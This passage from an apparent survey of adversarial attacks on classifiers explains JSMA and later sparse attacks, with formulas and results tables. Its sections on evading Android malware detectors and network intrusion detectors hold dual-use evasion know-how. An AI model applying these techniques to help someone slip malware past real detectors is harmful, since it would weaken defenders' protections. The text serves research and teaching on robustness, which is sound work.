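The two conditions then become one, that αᵢ is not negative, and the score becomes αᵢ². The map ranks pixels by the derivative of the target's probability and contains no separate information about the other classes. Searching over pairs is also unnecessary, because the score of a pair is (αᵢ + αⱼ)². The best pair is always the two pixels with the largest derivatives, and sorting a single list would find them.

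Papernot and colleagues used the logits because softmax produced extreme derivatives. Logits have no fixed sum, so raising the target's logit does not force the others down, and both conditions are needed. But a pixel can meet them and still make the target less likely. Combey and colleagues show this with the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability:

∂ log p_t/∂xᵢ = (1 − p_t) ∂z_t/∂xᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ

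The sum covers every class except the target and weights each by its current probability, whereas JSMA's β weights them all equally. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.1 and two rivals have 0.8 and 0.1. Brightening a pixel changes the logits at rates of 1 for the target, 3 for the leading rival and −5 for the weaker one. Then α is 1 and β is −2, so the pixel qualifies with a score of 2, but only because it lowers the logit of a class that was already unlikely to be predicted. The derivative above is 0.9 − (2.4 − 0.5) = −1, so brightening the pixel lowers the target's probability.

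With ten classes, most of β usually concerns classes of this kind. Wiyatno and Xu measured the effect by running the brightening attack both ways, with θ = +1 and no limit on the number of pixels. For each image they counted only the target class that needed the fewest rounds, and every attack succeeded.

| Dataset | Features changed, using probabilities | Features changed, using logits |
|---|---|---|
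| MNIST | 17.9 | 52.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17.5 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 42.2 |

These results contradict the advice to use logits, at least for ordinary networks and easy targets, probably because the softmax derivative gives the most weight to the classes that compete most with the target. The original concern about extreme values still applies to networks whose softmax is almost saturated. Defensive distillation is a training method that produces such networks, and the probability version of the attack fails almost completely against it.

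### The cost of a round

The saliency map uses only α and β for each pixel, so JSMA does not require the full Jacobian. One backward pass from the target's logit gives every α, and one from the sum of the other logits gives every β, so two passes are enough regardless of the number of classes.

The expensive part is the search over pairs. An image with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| Input | Features | Pairs to score in each round |
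|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 306,936 |
| Colour photograph, 299 × 299 | 268,203 | about 36 billion |

Storing one round of scores for the photograph as 32-bit numbers would take about 144 gigabytes. Papernot and colleagues mention that an attacker could score larger groups of pixels, but an MNIST digit has about 80 million groups of three.

The attack is fast on small images. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per adversarial example with a graphics processor, and they found that building the saliency map took the most computation. Combey and colleagues report that the CleverHans version made nine MNIST examples in two seconds on a dual-core laptop, but that JSMA does not scale to ImageNet. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues had seen no reason why the attack should perform worse on larger architectures. That may be true of deeper networks, which only slow the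 two backward passes, but it does not account for the effect of larger images.

A full search is not necessary. If one pixel has both a higher α and a lower β than another, replacing the second with the first in a qualifying pair always raises the score. An attacker could therefore discard any pixel if at least two others are better on both values, and still find the best pair. The computation this saves depends on how the derivatives are distributed.

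### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, which classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They started with one image of each digit and tried to make the network classify it as each of the nine others, with no limit on how many pixels could change. All 90 attempts succeeded, whether the attack brightened or darkened pixels. With brightening, the easiest case required changing two pixels and the hardest 108.

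They also ran the brightening attack on a completely black image, and the results for targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 were recognisable as those digits. The saliency map evidently reflects something of what the digits look like, so a long enough attack may start to produce an image of the target as well as exploiting a flaw.

The main evaluation used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets. Each image had nine targets, giving 270,000 attempts, all with θ = +1 and a limit of 14.5%.

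| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts in which the target class won | 97.10% |
| Average share of pixels changed, successful attempts | 4.02% (about 32 of 784) |
| Average share of pixels changed, all attempts | 4.44% |

The success rate was almost identical in the three sets, so the attack worked as well on images the network was trained on as on new ones. The rate is high for a targeted attack, which has to reach one particular class out of nine. Papernot and colleagues chose the limit after seeing that success hardly improved beyond it, so 97.10% is close to the highest rate this version of the attack can reach on this network.

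Darkening pixels was much less effective. It succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed 3.62% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels also removes the information a network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so an attacker who can only darken pixels can change only the strokes of the digit. If the search also considered black pixels, as the printed algorithm allows, some rounds would have changed nothing.

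When Wiyatno and Xu removed the limit on how many pixels the attack could use and counted only the easiest target, darkening succeeded on at least 95% of images in all three datasets. Its low success rate on MNIST thus seems to depend on the pixel limit and the difficulty of the targets.

### Which digits turn into which

The failures were concentrated in certain class pairs. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. The hardest target digits were 1 and 7, and the easiest were 0, 8 and 9. For pairs with low success rates, the attack also had to change more pixels when it succeeded.

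Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. In hard pairs, it took more changes to make the network stop predicting the original class, but after that, reaching the target took about as many changes as in other pairs. They concluded that the network classifies some digits more confidently than others. This explains why some digits are hard to start from, but less clearly why some are hard to reach. The direction of the attack could explain both, because brightening pixels only adds ink, and it is easier to make a 1 look like an 8 by adding ink than to make an 8 look like a 1.

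They summarised the difficulty of each pair in a measure called hardness. For a source class s and a target class t,

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

In this formula, τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate, not the L∞ limit. To estimate the integral, they ran the attack with nine limits between 0.3% and 38.3% of pixels, recorded τ and ε for each, and calculated the area under the curve with the trapezoidal rule. For example, if raising the limit took the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 and the average change from 2% to 4%, that interval would add 0.4 × 3% = 1.2% to the integral.

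A single limit gives one success rate and one average distortion, which can be hard to compare between pairs. Hardness combines them over a range of limits. Hardness is meaningful only if most attempts succeed at the largest limit. If a pair's success rate never exceeded 10%, its curve would cover very little area and the pair would look easy.

Measuring hardness takes thousands of attacks, so Papernot and colleagues also wanted a quantity that a defender could compute in advance for one image. Their adversarial distance is

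A(x, t) = 1 − (number of features with a positive score) / (number of features)

The scores come from the first saliency map, before the attack changes anything. A value near 1 means that few features can move the classification towards the target, which should make the attack hard. In practice, they counted pairs of pixels. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances varied across class pairs in a similar pattern to hardness, although they did not report a correlation between the two. They then proposed the smallest distance over many images and targets as a measure of a network's robustness.

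Adversarial distance depends on how many pixel pairs have a positive score, not on how large those scores are. In the toy classifier, one of the six pairs has a positive score for brightening, so the distance to B is 5/6 (0.83). One round of the attack changes the classifier's answer, even though that distance suggests a fairly safe image. An attacker on MNIST likewise needs only about 16 good pairs out of 306,936.

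The distance also depends on logit derivatives, which can change without changing the network's probabilities. For example, adding a large enough multiple of an image's total brightness to every logit would make β positive for every pixel but leave the probabilities unchanged. All the scores would then be zero, and the distance would be 1 for every image and target. The network would be perfectly robust by this measure, even though FGSM or JSMA on probabilities could fool it as easily as before. The distance may still be useful for comparing images within one ordinary network, which is how Papernot and colleagues tested it.

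As a first attempt at a defence, they added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training data and trained a new network. Attacks on it succeeded only 7.2% less often, though they changed 37.5% more pixels on average.

### Whether people can still read the digits

An adversarial example should fool the classifier but not a person. To check this, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants said whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. The group sizes in the three experiments add up to 461, so some people presumably took part more than once.

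| Images shown | Participants | Recognised as a digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74 | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels turned white | 184 (with the next row) | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% turned white | | not reported | 71% |
| Varying θ | 203 | 96% | 95% |

In the last experiment, people read the altered digits about as well as unaltered ones when θ was between −0.7 and +0.7. At −1 and +1, the share of correct answers fell to about 90%.

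Papernot and colleagues treat a change of 14.29% as the threshold below which people can still read the images. Nearly all the successful attacks stayed within it, so most of the adversarial examples kept their original meaning for human readers. But 14.29% is also the largest change possible under the attack's limit of 14.5%. The threshold may only reflect where they divided the images, in which case legibility could have declined gradually on both sides. People's error rate had already roughly doubled below the threshold, from 4.7% to 10%.

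The study also doesn't establish the paper's claim that people cannot perceive the perturbations. Participants named digits but were not asked whether an image looked altered, and a person can notice white specks around a 4 and still read it easily.

### Few changes, but large ones

A successful attack on MNIST made a perturbation that was small only in the L0 sense. It changed about 32 pixels, and with θ = +1 each one went to full intensity. If they all started black, the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is √32, or about 5.7. This L2 distance corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.20 per pixel, over three times the 0.058 with which Szegedy and colleagues had reduced a small MNIST network's accuracy to zero.

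Isolated white pixels on a black background are easy to see and detect. Papernot and colleagues found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in their adversarial examples than in the originals. A test based on this sum would have exposed the attack on MNIST, but they did not expect it to work reliably on other kinds of data.

An attacker can change more pixels by smaller amounts. Wiyatno and Xu tried this with a variant that can brighten or darken pixels and does not need a fixed target, using steps of 0.1 and changing no pixel by more than 0.5. On MNIST, the average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the average L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71. They also remark that digits altered in smaller steps look more like the originals, though they did not test this formally.

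Large steps also make the derivatives less reliable, because the possible error of a linear estimate grows with the square of the step. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well derivatives predict the change in the margin between the true class's logit and the highest wrong one when one more pixel is changed to an extreme value. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models, it was −0.21 to 0.04, which makes the predicted sizes practically useless.

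The highest-ranked pixels could be especially misleading. On two of the ImageNet models, the top 0.1% of candidates were predicted to reduce the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they increased it by 0.02 to 0.05. JSMA always takes the top-ranked pair and keeps the change whether or not it helped, so it has no protection against such errors. Its success on MNIST implies that derivatives were informative enough there, and recomputing them every round helps. But these measurements suggest that a faster pair search alone would not make JSMA reliable on large photographs.

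### Use outside images

Papernot and colleagues expected the attack to be most useful for inputs such as malware, where altering every feature a little is harder than it is in an image. The pair search also takes much less computation when the data has few features. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applied JSMA to readings from a water-treatment plant built for security research. Each record has 51 features, 25 from sensors and 26 from actuators such as pumps, so there are only 1,275 pairs to search.

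They used JSMA to make training data for a defence. They generated 112,480 altered records from recordings of 36 attacks on the plant, combined them with records of normal operation and trained detectors on the result. The detectors reached 95% accuracy on the original attack recordings, but the altered records came from those same recordings, so the test did not involve unfamiliar attacks. About 88% of the test records were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 88% of the time.

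Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested JSMA and seven other attacks on network intrusion detectors. JSMA's examples were among the least likely to fool other detectors. The attacks altered summary features of the traffic, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, rather than the packets themselves. A real intruder would still have to produce traffic with those features and keep the intrusion working, which a saliency map does not account for.

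## Later attacks that change few features

JSMA needs a target class and a fixed direction of change. It gives all other classes the same weight and cannot undo a poor choice of pixels. Later attacks removed these restrictions one by one, and the most recent use gradient descent instead of ranking pixels.

### Attacks without a target or a fixed direction

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer does not need to choose a target class, so Wiyatno and Xu proposed a non-targeted JSMA. It applies the darkening map to the true class to find pixels that, when brightened, lower that class's output and raise the others. The attack stops as soon as the network predicts any other class.

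Maximal JSMA also chooses whether to brighten or darken pixels. In each round it scores every pair of pixels for every class and takes the pair with the highest score under either saliency map. It then moves both pixels in the direction that favours the class with that score, or in the opposite direction if that is the true class. The class can differ from one round to the next. To avoid brightening and darkening the same pixel forever, the attack records past changes and drops any pixel that has moved both ways.

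The table gives the average number of features changed when each step sets a pixel to an end of its range. The JSMA and non-targeted rows are for brightening pixels.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA on probabilities, easiest target | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Non-targeted, on probabilities | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Maximal, on probabilities | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
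| JSMA on logits, easiest target | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Non-targeted, on logits | 20.0 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Maximal, on logits | 15.3 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

When the saliency map is computed from probabilities, Maximal JSMA changes a few pixels fewer than JSMA on MNIST and slightly more on the other two datasets. But the JSMA figures count only the easiest of nine targets, so an attacker would have to run nine attacks per image to match them. When the map is computed from logits, dropping the target cuts the number of changes by about half or more. A likely reason is that the non-targeted map gives the true class its own factor, whereas in JSMA the true class is one of nine equally weighted terms in a sum.

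### Weighted and Taylor JSMA

Combey and colleagues kept the target and corrected that sum. Their weighted JSMA multiplies each rival's derivative by the rival's current probability:

βᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ

The sum covers every class except the target, and the rest of the saliency map stays the same. A class with a probability near zero now has almost no influence, which makes sense because its probability can hardly fall further. The new condition also guarantees that slightly brightening a qualifying pixel raises the target's probability. JSMA accepted the pixel in the earlier example with a β of −2. Its weighted β is 0.8 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.9, so the new map rejects it.

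Taylor JSMA also accounts for how far each pixel can still move. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it multiplies both α and the weighted β by 1 − xᵢ. JSMA normally turns a selected pixel fully white, so multiplying the derivative by this remaining distance gives a linear estimate of the actual effect. Suppose a pixel at 0.9 has α = 2 and a weighted β of −2, while a black pixel has α = 1 and a weighted β of −1. Weighted JSMA scores them 4 and 1 and selects the first, while Taylor JSMA scores them 0.04 and 1 and selects the second.

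Combey and colleagues ran all three attacks on the test images that their networks classified correctly. They targeted every wrong class and allowed at most 112 features to change.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST features changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

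The averages cover only successful attacks. The two newer attacks also succeed on harder cases, so their reduction in the number of changed features is probably larger than the difference between the averages. JSMA's success rate is lower here than the 97% that Papernot and colleagues reported, because the MNIST network is more accurate. On a less accurate network, JSMA reached 96.7% and the newer attacks more than 99.5%.

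The gain in speed depends on whether the attacker processes images one at a time or in batches. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA, 3,092 with the weighted version and 2,797 with the Taylor version. In batches of 1,000, all three took about 250 seconds, because a batch ends only when its slowest image is finished.

They also built untargeted versions and tested them on GTSRB, a set of road-sign photographs in 43 classes. The figures are for 1,000 images.

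| Attack | Success | Features changed | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.4% | 20.7 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted, weighted | 95.3% | 17.6 | 760 |
| Non-targeted, Taylor | 96.9% | 15.9 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.4% | 19.0 | 7,470 |
| Maximal, weighted | 99.4% | 15.5 | 6,302 |

The Taylor version ran more than five times as fast as non-targeted JSMA, but judging by the success rates and feature counts, it needed only about a third fewer rounds. The extra arithmetic in each round is negligible, so most of the speedup probably comes from the software.

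### Starting from every pixel

All these variants start with an unchanged image and add pixels to the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with every pixel available and removes them. It relies on their L2 attack, which uses gradient descent to minimise the squared length of the perturbation plus c times a penalty. The penalty is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's, or zero once the target wins. Each iteration has three steps:

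1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still available.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the derivative of the penalty at the new image, which estimates how much that pixel contributed.
3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value and freeze it.

The attack repeats this until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last successful result. Ranking pixels only by the size of their change would be simpler, but it led to perturbations with 1.5 times as many pixels. Each L2 attack starts from the previous solution to save time. The constant c starts very low and doubles until the L2 attack succeeds.

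On the toy classifier with B as the target, the L2 attack first changes the four pixels by about (−0.086, −0.043, +0.043, +0.043). Changing the first pixel closes 0.17 of the 0.3 gap between the logits, and changing each of the others closes 0.043, so the attack freezes the others one after another. In the end it darkens only the first pixel, by just over 0.15, whereas JSMA would have darkened it to 0.

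Carlini and Wagner's method can readjust every remaining pixel in each iteration, but it never unfreezes a pixel, so the final set of changed pixels may not be the smallest possible. The table gives the average number of changes in their tests on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Dataset and target | Their L0 attack | JSMA on logits | JSMA on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
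| MNIST, random | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 | 150 | 240 |

Every attack succeeded on every image, except that JSMA on logits succeeded 98% of the time with the hardest MNIST target. JSMA reliably finds adversarial examples on small images when it has no pixel limit, but it changes two to ten times as many pixels as necessary. The CIFAR-10 ratios are less certain because JSMA treats a pixel's three colour values as separate features.

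JSMA had produced recognisable digits for some targets when it started from a black image. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, also starting from a black image, made the network predict each digit without producing anything a person could recognise. JSMA's images apparently resembled digits because it changed more pixels than were needed to change the network's prediction.

JSMA could not run on ImageNet because its search over pairs of pixels was too large, and without that search its success fell dramatically. Carlini and Wagner recorded it as failing on every image, which reflects the computation JSMA needs more than any measured resistance of the network. Their own attack always succeeded, changing an average of 48 pixels when any wrong class would do, 410 for an average target and 5,200 for the least likely class.

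The improvement takes more computation. Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA implementation. Combey and colleagues found a much larger gap on CIFAR-10, where nine examples took about an hour and a half with Carlini and Wagner's code and 100 seconds with weighted or Taylor JSMA. On the road signs, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 13.6 features on average, two fewer than weighted Maximal JSMA, but it took over 40 times as long and succeeded slightly less often.

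### A smooth count: σ-zero

Gradient descent cannot reduce a count of changed features directly. The count stays at 1 for a feature whether its change is 0.5 or 0.001, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where the count jumps. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With their setting of σ = 0.001 and pixels from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, one of 0.03 as 0.47 and one of 0.001 as 0.001. The slope at 0.03 is about a thousand times the slope at 0.5, so gradient descent pushes small changes towards zero and barely affects large ones.

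The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of features, plus a loss. While the classifier is still right, the loss is 1 plus the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds the next highest, so the gradient mostly pushes the input towards misclassification. Once the classifier is wrong, the loss is zero and the attack only has to reduce the sum.

Used alone, the smooth count leaves tiny changes in every feature, so after each step the attack sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image fools the classifier and falls while it doesn't. The step size and the adjustments to the threshold both shrink over the run, and the attack returns the successful perturbation that changes the fewest features. Unlike JSMA, it can undo a change to a feature and later change that feature again, and it doesn't search over pairs of features.

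The table compares it with two other attacks that look for the fewest changes. The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and follows the class boundary back towards the original. Fast Minimum-Norm is a quicker gradient method that works with several distance measures. Each attack ran for up to 1,000 steps. Colour values are counted separately.

| Model | σ-zero, median changes | Brendel and Bethge | Fast Minimum-Norm |
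|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 16 | 19 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 11 | 16 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 32 | 34 | 52 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | 7 | 12 |

σ-zero took 1.2 seconds per image on the ImageNet model, compared with 232 for Brendel and Bethge's attack and 0.7 for Fast Minimum-Norm. The medians probably include images that the model misclassifies without any attack, which count as zero, so a correctly classified photograph may need more than five changes. That doesn't affect the ranking. σ-zero also fooled these models on every image when it had no limit on the number of changes.

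### A trainable mask: Sparse-PGD

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) fixes the number of pixels to change in advance. It writes the perturbation as magnitudes multiplied by a mask, which is 1 for those pixels and 0 for all others. It updates the magnitudes with PGD's sign steps and limits them only to keep pixel values in the valid range.

The mask consists of zeros and ones, so gradient descent cannot adjust it gradually. Instead, each pixel has a continuous score, and the mask selects the pixels with the highest scores. With a limit of two pixels and scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1, it selects the first two. If the next step raises the third score to 1.6, the third pixel replaces the second. The selection has no useful derivative, so the backward pass skips it and treats the scores as if they affected the image smoothly. If the mask stays the same for three steps without success, the attack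 resets the scores to random values.

The attack has two versions. One updates the magnitudes of only the selected pixels, which refines the current choice. The other updates all magnitudes, so that a pixel already has a useful value when the mask selects it.

The table gives accuracy under the more damaging of the two versions, under Sparse-RS (a random search that uses no gradients) and under a combination of all three attacks. Each attack ran for up to 10,000 steps. A pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values change.

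| Network | No attack | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10, 20 pixels* | | | | |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 trained against L∞ attacks | 84.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Trained against L1 attacks | 80.7% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Trained on Sparse-PGD examples | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| *ImageNet-100, 200 pixels* | | | | |
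| Ordinary ResNet-34 | 83.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Trained on Sparse-PGD examples | 86.2% | 77.8% | 61.4% | 61.2% |

Training against L∞ attacks gives little protection against changes to 2% of the pixels. Training on sparse examples helps a great deal, but testing with Sparse-PGD alone overstates the benefit by 16 to 20 percentage points, which Zhong and Liu attribute to gradient masking. Sparse-PGD's main advantage is that it needs only 20 steps per image during training, too few for random search to be useful.

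In their own tests, Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with Sparse-PGD at 1,000 steps. When the attacks could change 24 colour values, σ-zero fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on 77.1% of images, against 66.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD. With 100 values on the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18, σ-zero reached 99.7% and Sparse-PGD 95.4%. On another CIFAR-10 model, Sparse-PGD was ahead by 55.9% to 55.7%. These results favour σ-zero for short tests that count colour values separately, but Zhong and Liu designed Sparse-PGD to count whole pixels and ran it for ten times as long.

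### Android malware

Many inputs have features whose values can't be changed by small amounts. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted JSMA to Android apps from DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Each app is a list of 545,333 features, each 1 if the app has a property, such as requesting camera access, and 0 if it doesn't.

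The attack can only add features, because removing one might break the app. It can add at most 20, all of which must be declared in the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions. In each round, the attack computes the derivatives of the "benign" probability and switches on the permitted feature with the largest positive derivative. It doesn't need to search for pairs of features, because it ranks features by derivatives of probabilities rather than logits.

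Changing a feature from 0 to 1 is the largest possible step, so the derivative at 0 may predict its effect badly. Even so, across 35 trained networks, between 35% and 84% of the malicious apps that a network had detected were classified as benign after the attack added an average of 10 to 18 features. These changes are substantial, since the average malicious app has 62 features. Grosse and colleagues also tried training detectors on fewer features as a defence. A detector that used only manifest features, which are the ones the attack can change, misclassified up to 99% of the altered malware.

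### Why a feature vector may describe nothing

An image classifier's features are pixel values, so any valid list of them can be displayed as an image. A malware detector's features are a summary that software extracts from a program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that this extraction usually cannot be reversed, because different programs can have the same features and some combinations of features match no program. A gradient attack outputs only a list of features, so an attacker must still find a program that has them.

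Editing the program to produce one desired feature usually changes others too, called side-effect features. For example, code that adds one system call may also add others. The detector's score depends on all the features, so the side effects can cancel the intended gain.

They set out four requirements for a real attack:

- The attacker must have a way to make the change.
- The object must still do what it did before.
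- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive any cleaning or filtering before classification.

Grosse and colleagues' additions preserve the app's behaviour, but Pierazzi and colleagues object that simple preprocessing could remove them, for instance by detecting permissions the app never uses. The requirements make attacks harder but not impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues worked directly on apps from a dataset of 170,000 and evaded both the DREBIN detector and a hardened version of it, usually within minutes per app.

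### Network records

Altered tabular records can fail simpler validity checks. Tabular data often represent a category with one column per option, so a connection that uses TCP has a 1 under TCP and a 0 under UDP and ICMP. An FGSM step of 0.1 could turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which doesn't represent any protocol. Rounding the values back to (1, 0, 0) makes them valid again but removes that part of the attack.

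Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often attacks produce invalid network records. They attacked an intrusion detector trained on NSL-KDD, a standard set of network connection records, with seven methods, including FGSM, BIM, PGD and JSMA. They then rounded the yes-or-no features and discarded any record whose protocol, service and connection status were incompatible. For the worst method, 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid.

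The table gives their severity score, which measures the harm an attack does as a percentage, before and after this filter. The attacks used a small neural network to make the records, which Grini and colleagues then gave to other models.

| Model tested | JSMA | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.3 → 25.6 | 36.1 → 1.6 | 51.8 → 1.7 |
| Random forest | 41.6 → 4.3 | 42.1 → 4.2 | 48.0 → 4.3 |
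| Nearest neighbours | 35.4 → 44.1 | 35.8 → 0.8 | 37.7 → 0.9 |
| Convolutional network | 23.8 → 10.0 | 23.2 → 0.1 | 54.7 → 0.2 |

FGSM and BIM lose nearly all their effect because they change every column. JSMA keeps much more of its effect on three of the four models, and Grini and colleagues judge it the most practical of the seven. But Carlini and Wagner's attack produced the smallest share of invalid records and kept a score of 31.4 on the random forest, while JSMA's score fell to 4.3, so the case for JSMA is less clear than they suggest.

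They also found that FGSM, BIM and PGD produced no valid records when they attacked a convolutional network, and took this as a sign that complex models are more robust. But these attacks ignore the rules while they search, so their failure is little evidence of how an attack that follows the rules from the start would perform.

The filter is also fairly lenient, since it checks categories but not arithmetic, such as whether the average packet size equals total bytes divided by the number of packets. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same omission in earlier work on universal perturbations, which are single changes meant to fool a detector on many records. Its own attack includes such relations. *NetDiffuser* (2026) likewise enforces the constraints of network data while generating adversarial traffic, instead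 of discarding invalid records afterwards.

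## Misleading gradients and training on one-step attacks

FGSM, BIM and JSMA can fail on a network that is still easy to fool. They rely on derivatives at or near the original input, and those derivatives can be uninformative even when adversarial examples exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. Some defences mask gradients deliberately, but training a network on FGSM examples can also do so unintentionally.

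### A loss curve that points the wrong way

Suppose a two-class classifier labels an image correctly, and an attacker can change one feature by an amount u between −1 and 1. The loss is 0.1 at the original image. As u decreases from 0, the loss rises slowly in a straight line to 0.6 at u = −1. As u increases, the loss dips to 0.05 at u = 0.1 and then climbs steeply to 2.75 at u = 1. The classifier mislabels the image when the true class has a probability below one half, which corresponds to a loss above about 0.69 and occurs when u is above about 0.31.

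The slope at the original image is −0.5, so FGSM moves left to u = −1, where the classifier still classifies the image correctly. BIM takes smaller steps in the same direction and ends at the same point. Yet a randomly chosen permitted change would fool the classifier about 34% of the time. PGD starts from a random point and succeeds whenever that point is above u = 0.1, which happens 45% of the time.

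A flat loss curve causes a similar failure. If the loss is constant around the input, the gradient and its sign are both zero, so neither FGSM nor BIM changes the image.

### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then showed that distilled networks were nearly as easy to fool as ordinary ones.

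Distillation originally meant training a small network to imitate a large one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and a constant T, called the temperature, which divides the logits before softmax:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by T.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image, still at temperature T.
3. Train a new network on those probabilities instead of the original labels, again at temperature T.
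4. Use the new network with T set to 1.

During training, the network has to produce logits about T times larger than usual to make up for the division. The last step removes the division, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the absolute logits, which averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

If logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 100 times larger, the second class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, too small for a 32-bit number to hold at normal precision, and the first class's probability rounds to exactly 1. If the first class is the true one, the whole input gradient rounds to zero, so L-BFGS and FGSM have no gradient to follow and fail. JSMA also fails when it uses probabilities, as it did in the version Papernot and his co-authors tested. On MNIST, the attack success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T =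 100.

Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every image. Their penalty uses the logits directly, so its gradient never passes through softmax. L-BFGS worked again with this penalty, and also when they divided the logits by T before softmax. The table gives the average distance their attacks needed to reach a random target, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
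|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They call the benefit marginal. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%. Even so, an L∞ distance of 0.023 is only about six brightness levels out of 255.

Large logits only partly explain why attacks fail on distilled networks. Dividing the logits by T made L-BFGS work but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why. JSMA also failed when it used logits, where no rounding occurs. Carlini and Wagner blame the equal weight JSMA gives every class, and argue that larger logits make this flaw worse. But multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies all of JSMA's derivatives by 100, so the same pixels qualify and their ranking stays the same. Distillation must therefore also change the network in some other way.

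### Defences that hide the gradient

Masking turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking that results from a defence's design, which the paper calls obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the perturbation limits in the original papers. The paper also identified three causes of obfuscated gradients and a way around each.

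| Cause | Effect on the gradient | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| An operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding | Missing or wrong | Use a smooth substitute on the backward pass only |
| Random changes to the network or the input | Different every time | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A long loop that processes the input before classification | Vanishes or explodes | Search over inputs that the loop leaves unchanged |

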